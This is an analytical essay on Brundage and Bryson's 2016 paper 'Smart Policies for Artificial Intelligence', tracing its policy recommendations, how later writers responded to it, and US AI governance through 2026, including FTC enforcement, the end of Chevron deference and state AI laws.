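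Brundage and Bryson took a warning from the Human Genome Project, the international effort to map human DNA. Its American funders had set aside between 3 and 5 per cent of their budgets for a programme on ethical, legal and social implications. Its scholars studied topics such as genetic privacy, largely apart from the laboratories. According to the essay, the programme was widely thought to have changed neither policy nor the science. Brundage and Bryson concluded that AI ethics and safety research should, where possible, take place within technical projects, and that grants should pay for ethics training for students. An ethicist who joins a project at the start can object to a dataset before a system is trained on it.

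This arrangement has a drawback that Brundage and Bryson did not discuss. A researcher paid by a project will find it harder to conclude that the project should stop. They wanted neutral funding for studying commercial AI for much the same reason, so a sensible programme would probably fund both embedded and independent work.

Later measures did part of what the paper asked. The CHIPS and Science Act directed the National Science Foundation to require applicants to address the ethical and social effects of their research in their proposals. This brings those questions into technical projects but does not pay anyone to study them there. In 2023 the foundation also partnered with Open Philanthropy, a private funder, to open a grant programme for safe machine learning.

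### An AI Extension Service

Brundage and Bryson doubted that funding research was enough to spread its benefits widely. In energy, the government had also needed demonstration projects and tax incentives. They expected that if private industry led the spread of AI, too little of it would be used in areas such as poverty relief and rare diseases, where it might be valuable but not profitable.

Brundage and Bryson proposed an AI Extension Service, modelled on two older programmes. Since 1914, agricultural extension has paid advisers linked to public universities to bring research findings to farmers. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership, begun in the late 1980s, does something similar for smaller manufacturers through centres in every state. The AI service would help non-profits, local governments and small businesses. A town's water department, for example, might want to use years of repair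 records to predict which pipes will burst next, but have nobody who could build the system or judge a salesman's claims about one.

The service would also give AI experts an appealing career in government, with a wider range of problems than a company could offer. Its staff would help design many systems, so they could encourage good practice on safety, transparency and public involvement. Brundage and Bryson acknowledged that this might not directly affect a large share of AI applications, though it could set an example for private projects.

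The service's weak point is recruitment, because it was supposed to relieve the shortage of government experts but would first have to hire the same people other agencies could not attract. The need has also changed since 2016, when a small organisation usually had to have an AI system built for it. Today it can subscribe to a general-purpose one in minutes. The water department's harder problem now is knowing whether to trust the system's answers, and it still needs an adviser for that.

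Existing federal programmes cover parts of the idea. Manufacturing Extension Partnership centres advise manufacturers on AI. The General Services Administration's AI centre and its USAi.gov platform, launched in August 2025 to speed up AI adoption, are meant for federal agencies, not for the town's water department. Langevin notes criticism that USAi.gov could lead agencies to adopt AI hastily and without proper oversight.

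### Planning for more than one future

Last, the paper proposed a continuing, government-wide effort to study possible futures for AI, under the new commission or an existing body such as the White House science office. Each agency would consider how it could use AI for the public good and how its work might have to change. Brundage and Bryson thought it was worth planning for AI that could match people across a wide range of mental tasks, though they did not claim to know when, or whether, that would happen.

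Brundage and Bryson wanted robust plans, meaning plans that would work tolerably well in several futures. Suppose the Department of Education has to decide what job training to support for the next 15 years. If it relies on a single forecast, it may put all its money into programming courses, and much of that training may be wasted if machines learn to program. With scenario planning, officials would describe several futures, including one in which AI advances slowly and one in which it takes over most office work, and test each training plan against all of them. They might then choose broader courses, which would not be the best preparation for any one future, including the one originally forecast. Somebody would still have to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, and the essay offers no method for doing so.

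The 2019 order required agencies to write plans that could have been a start, but the plans concerned regulatory powers and few agencies wrote them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a closer match. It called for an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Department of Labor, which would publish regular analyses and plan for scenarios with different levels of AI impact. The hub would study work and training, so it would cover the example above but not health or city planning.

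The Super Intelligence Force has also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the study's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and the control and accountability of AI models. The study is a single report on risk, due from a task force with a 120-day deadline, whereas Brundage and Bryson wanted officials to keep revising their plans as the technology changed.

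## How did other writers respond, and does the description still fit?

Few writers have made much use of "Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence". Those who cite it have mostly borrowed its three categories or its claim that AI policy already existed, and have paid less attention to its recommendations.

### Writers who borrowed the categories

Perry and Uuk (2019) reuse the three categories most fully, in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*. They were interested in how governments could reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and they thought researchers had neglected what happens to a proposal as it passes through a legislature and a bureaucracy. They sorted the available policies using the same categories, crediting only Brundage, but asked whether a policy was aimed at reducing the risks of AI, where Brundage and Bryson had asked whether it was aimed at AI.

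In their version, international agreements on AI and money for AI safety research are direct policies. A general privacy law is indirect, because it would slow developers down by leaving them with less training data. A basic income is also indirect, since it might have no effect on AI itself but could prevent unrest if machines put many people out of work. Their third category covers policies that make good policy on AI risk easier to pass and carry out, such as reforming government procedures that are too slow to keep up with the technology.

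Perry and Uuk's version improves on the original AI-relevant category, the weakest part of the scheme. It covers the government's ability to act on AI, so it clearly relates to AI policy, and it would include some of what Brundage and Bryson recommended, such as faster hiring. The indirect category is as broad as before.

Perry and Uuk added a second classification, taken from the political scientist Theodore Lowi. Regulatory policies restrict or encourage behaviour, and distributive policies spend general funds on a project that benefits one group. Redistributive policies move wealth across the whole of society, and constituency policies change the government's own structure and rules. Lowi argued that each type produces its own kind of politics. Perry and Uuk expected a basic income to cause a national argument between those who would gain and those who would lose, while safety standards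 would mainly involve regulators, experts and businesses.

Brundage and Bryson hardly discuss who might oppose their proposals, but Lowi's policy types help identify likely opponents. Research grants and an AI Extension Service are distributive policies, so they create grateful recipients and few obvious losers. A federal commission is a constituency policy, and its most likely opponents are agencies that would lose some authority. Perry and Uuk suggested starting with policies that need little political capital or make later ones easier, such as an advisory body. That is a better reason to begin with an advisory commission than the essay's general appeal to the history of new agencies.

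In *AI Federalism* (2021), Jobin, Güttel and colleagues collected 40 policy documents on AI from the German states. Their review of earlier research cited Brundage and Bryson's three categories as one account of what AI policy includes, but they did not sort the German documents into those categories. They also cited the paper for the fact that American states had passed laws on driverless cars.

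Jobin and colleagues searched German state governments' websites for the German term for artificial intelligence and its abbreviation, KI. They found that state documents rarely mentioned AI before the national strategy of autumn 2018, and that most states published their own AI strategies in 2019 or 2020. This is good evidence of when the states started to talk about AI. But the states control basic education and the police, and they were making decisions in both areas long before 2018. Brundage and Bryson would have counted some of those decisions as de facto AI policy, and a search for "artificial intelligence" cannot find them.

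### What the authors did with their own argument

In a book chapter dated October 2018, Bryson cited the essay for the claim that AI "already exists in a regulatory framework". She wrote that nobody was proposing to introduce regulation to AI, because the only question was whether the existing framework needed improving.

The chapter's wording is stronger than the 2016 essay's, but it depends on a broader definition of regulation. The essay had kept regulation separate from research funding. In the chapter, Bryson counted government investment as regulation and wrote that governments had so far mostly "up-regulated" AI by paying for it. If a research grant is regulation, then AI was certainly regulated in 2016. But Hassabis had been talking about restrictions, so the broader definition is no better as a reply to him than the old one.

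Bryson also relied less on new institutions and more on existing law. She argued that legislation is deliberately slow so that people and businesses can plan, and that it cannot be expected to keep pace with AI. Governments might not need to change it at all if they used the ordinary means of tracing responsibility to hold organisations responsible for what their AI systems did. A bank whose software illegally refused loans would have to show that it had taken proper care, just as it would if its staff had refused them. Companies would then have to work out how to keep the necessary records. She still ended by recommending a "portfolio of regulatory policies and agencies".

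Brundage cited the essay in his dissertation as an example of what his supervisor, David Guston, called the "politics of novelty". People may describe a technology as new when they want funding and as ordinary when someone proposes to govern it. Brundage thought calls to wait because AI was immature had a similar effect, since they protected researchers from outside interference while AI was already changing society. This may explain why the argument for waiting was popular among AI researchers, but it does not show that the argument was wrong.

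The dissertation is more useful as a test of the essay's last recommendation, that the government should plan for several possible futures. In June 2017 Brundage helped run a scenario planning workshop on AI. The participants ran out of time before finishing their scenarios, and he thought the group had been too narrow. He also concluded that people benefit mainly from taking part, because reading somebody else's scenarios does much less to change their assumptions. Experienced organisers are also scarce. These problems make the recommendation harder to carry out than it sounds, since Brundage and Bryson wanted agencies across the government to plan this way continually.

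"Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence" left open how far citizens should influence AI policy, and Brundage and Bryson later gave rather different answers. Brundage wanted AI governance to become much more democratic. He attended two of the 2016 White House workshops and found them a poor way to involve the public, with a narrow range of opinion about the future and little beyond lectures and questions. He preferred a NASA-supported series of events about asteroids, in which a representative group of ordinary people learned the basics, discussed scenarios and asked experts questions while the agency was choosing between several options.

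Bryson was more doubtful about asking the public what it wants from AI. She compared it to asking people which science fiction film they would most like to see come true, because they may well choose something impossible or something they would regret. She thought the public should set political priorities through its government, and expert negotiators accountable to voters should work out the policies.

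### Similar and opposing work at the time

Three days after Brundage and Bryson posted their essay, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. Its panel, led by the computer scientist Peter Stone, recommended that every level of government acquire technical expertise in AI. The panel thought that regulating AI in general would be a mistake, because AI is not one thing and its risks vary greatly between fields. In October, the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* recommended that agencies consult senior technical experts when regulating products that use AI. Where existing rules already covered a risk, officials were to first ask whether those rules were good enough.

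All of this resembles the paper, but the Stanford panel had been working for about a year and cannot have taken its conclusions from something posted that week. The White House had six weeks to draw on it. Brundage could have made the same points in person at the workshops, but no particular recommendation can be traced to him. The resemblance is more likely because anyone who looked closely at how the government handled AI in 2016 would have noticed that it had too few experts.

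In his 2017 primer on AI policy, Calo thanked Brundage and described the American approach as piecemeal. According to Perry and Uuk's summary, he also said that governments lack expertise and policy tools and have mistaken ideas of what AI is. The primer closely resembles the essay, but Calo had already made the argument about expertise in 2014, and Brundage and Bryson had drawn it from him.

Most of the public argument was still about regulation. Amitai and Oren Etzioni write in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2017) that whether AI needed regulating was one of the main topics at the White House workshops. They also describe how, in 2009, the president of AI researchers' main American association appointed a panel to consider guidelines for research and policies that might limit how autonomous systems behave. This was an attempt by a profession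 to govern itself, so it falls outside Brundage and Bryson's definition of policy.

The case that Thierer and colleagues made for permissionless innovation is compatible with the existence of de facto AI policy, and may even depend on it, because a government that allows experiments and deals with harm afterwards needs courts that can award compensation and agencies that can punish fraud. A shorter Mercatus Center paper on the subject recommended that policymakers support growth while keeping appropriate oversight and accountability for consumers. In Brundage and Bryson's terms, that means little direct AI policy and effective indirect policy.

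The two sides' real disagreement is about preparation. The Mercatus paper predicted that AI would replace repetitive, low-skilled work first, and cited the new jobs that had followed earlier technological revolutions as a reason for optimism. Brundage and Bryson also doubted that AI would reduce the total number of jobs, but they thought schools should already be changing what they teach. Who is right depends on how quickly displaced workers can find new jobs without help, not on whether education policy already exists.

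The Mercatus Center's *AI Policy Challenges*, an undated web guide, continues to describe AI policy in the way the essay had objected to. It calls AI policy "still in its infancy" and finds little AI law or policy, with only a handful of relevant federal laws. Yet it also discusses government research funding, chip supply and the talent shortage, and Brundage and Bryson had used funding and talent as examples of AI policy. Both views can be right, because the guide counts laws about AI, while Brundage and Bryson counted government decisions that affect it.

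### Old laws applied to AI

Since 2016 several organisations have begun the detailed work that Brundage and Bryson left undone. In 2024 the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, catalogued powers that federal agencies already held and could apply to AI. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, has produced similar work. These catalogues are more useful than the essay's description of a patchwork because they link specific agencies to specific statutes.

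Consumer protection is an example of such a power. Brundage and Bryson listed it among the indirect policies because a strong agency can punish companies that deceive customers about what an AI product can do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against unfair and deceptive business practices. To prove a practice unfair, it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

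In December 2023 the FTC applied this test to Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the commission, the system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed innocent customers around the shops or called the police. Rite Aid had not told customers about the system, so they could hardly avoid it. The company had also failed to check the system's accuracy. The FTC needed no new law about AI to bring the case, and Rite Aid settled by accepting a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance.

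The case also shows the limits of old laws. Rite Aid started using the system in 2012, so the remedy came 11 years later, and it bound only one company. To make every retailer test such systems in advance, the FTC would need to write a general rule, which involves a long procedure and a greater risk of losing in court.

That risk has grown. Under Chevron deference, a doctrine dating from 1984, judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* explains why this mattered for AI. Supporters of the doctrine argued that agencies know more than judges about technical subjects and can respond to change faster than Congress. Both advantages are especially valuable for AI, which is poorly understood and often behaves unexpectedly. LawAI expected that without deference, agencies would find it harder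 to write new AI rules under old statutes. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although Congress can still pass a law expressly leaving a question to an agency.

The ruling makes the expertise that Brundage and Bryson wanted the government to acquire somewhat less valuable. An agency with excellent AI engineers can still investigate a company and explain to a court how its system went wrong, but it can no longer expect the court to accept its view of how broadly a law that predates computers applies.

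How an agency uses its existing authority also depends on who leads it. In 2024 the FTC issued an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The statute had not changed by December 2025, but the FTC, under new leadership, cancelled the order that month, citing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A list of an agency's powers therefore shows what it could do, which may be very different from what it is doing.

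### New laws about AI

The essay's description is dated in one obvious respect. Brundage and Bryson wrote that only a few of the policies in the patchwork were explicitly about AI. Curl and Rozenshtein, in a count published in March 2026, found that state legislators had introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The count shows that direct AI policy has become an ordinary part of state lawmaking, but not how much of AI the states now govern, because it treats minor and major bills alike.

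The new laws also differ in what they regulate. The essay's examples of direct policy concerned cars, drones and weapons, each of which already had a regulator or a responsible department. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in September 2025, applies to developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, whatever people use the models for. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Brundage and Bryson had emphasised that AI was a general purpose technology, but nearly all the direct regulation they could cite in 2016 dealt with particular uses.

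People disagree about whether states should be doing this. One argument in favour, which Jobin and colleagues take from the legal scholar Chad Squitieri, is that if a state tries a rule that turns out to be wrong, the mistake will be easier to reverse than a national one. The argument is weaker for general-purpose models than for driverless cars. A company can keep its cars out of one state, but a developer may find it simpler to change a model for everyone, in which case the state's mistake affects the whole country.

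President Trump took the opposite side in December 2025 with an executive order against what he considered excessive state regulation. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It is direct AI policy by the essay's definition because it is plainly aimed at AI, but its immediate purpose is to remove other direct AI policy. The essay's three categories describe how a policy is connected with the technology, so they are not much help in a dispute over who makes the rules. Lowi's constituency type, which Perry and Uuk added, fits the order better.

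Export controls on chips are hard to classify as direct or indirect AI policy. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and one of the main aims is to limit China's ability to build powerful AI systems. Brundage and Bryson knew that better hardware had sped up AI, but they did not consider that a government might control AI by controlling the hardware. The rules apply to hardware, which suggests indirect policy, but they are direct if a policy's aim decides its category. Recording the aim and the object separately, as "aimed at AI, applied to chips", would be more informative.

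The 2026 agreement by six AI companies to hire outside safety auditors fits the description worst. The government took part, so the agreement is policy in the essay's broad sense. But the companies will choose and pay the auditors, and much of the effect will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see. The essay contains little about arrangements in which private firms do the checking.

By 2019, Brundage himself had moved towards studying decisions that companies make without any government, such as whether to publish a model that others could misuse. His dissertation discusses these decisions at length. Its main example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 while exchanging views with other laboratories that were building similar systems. Brundage worked at OpenAI until 2024, and in January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute,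 a non-profit organisation that promotes independent audits of the leading AI companies. This is consistent with the view he and Bryson took in 2016 that people outside the industry need to understand the technology, although they wanted the government to employ most of those people.
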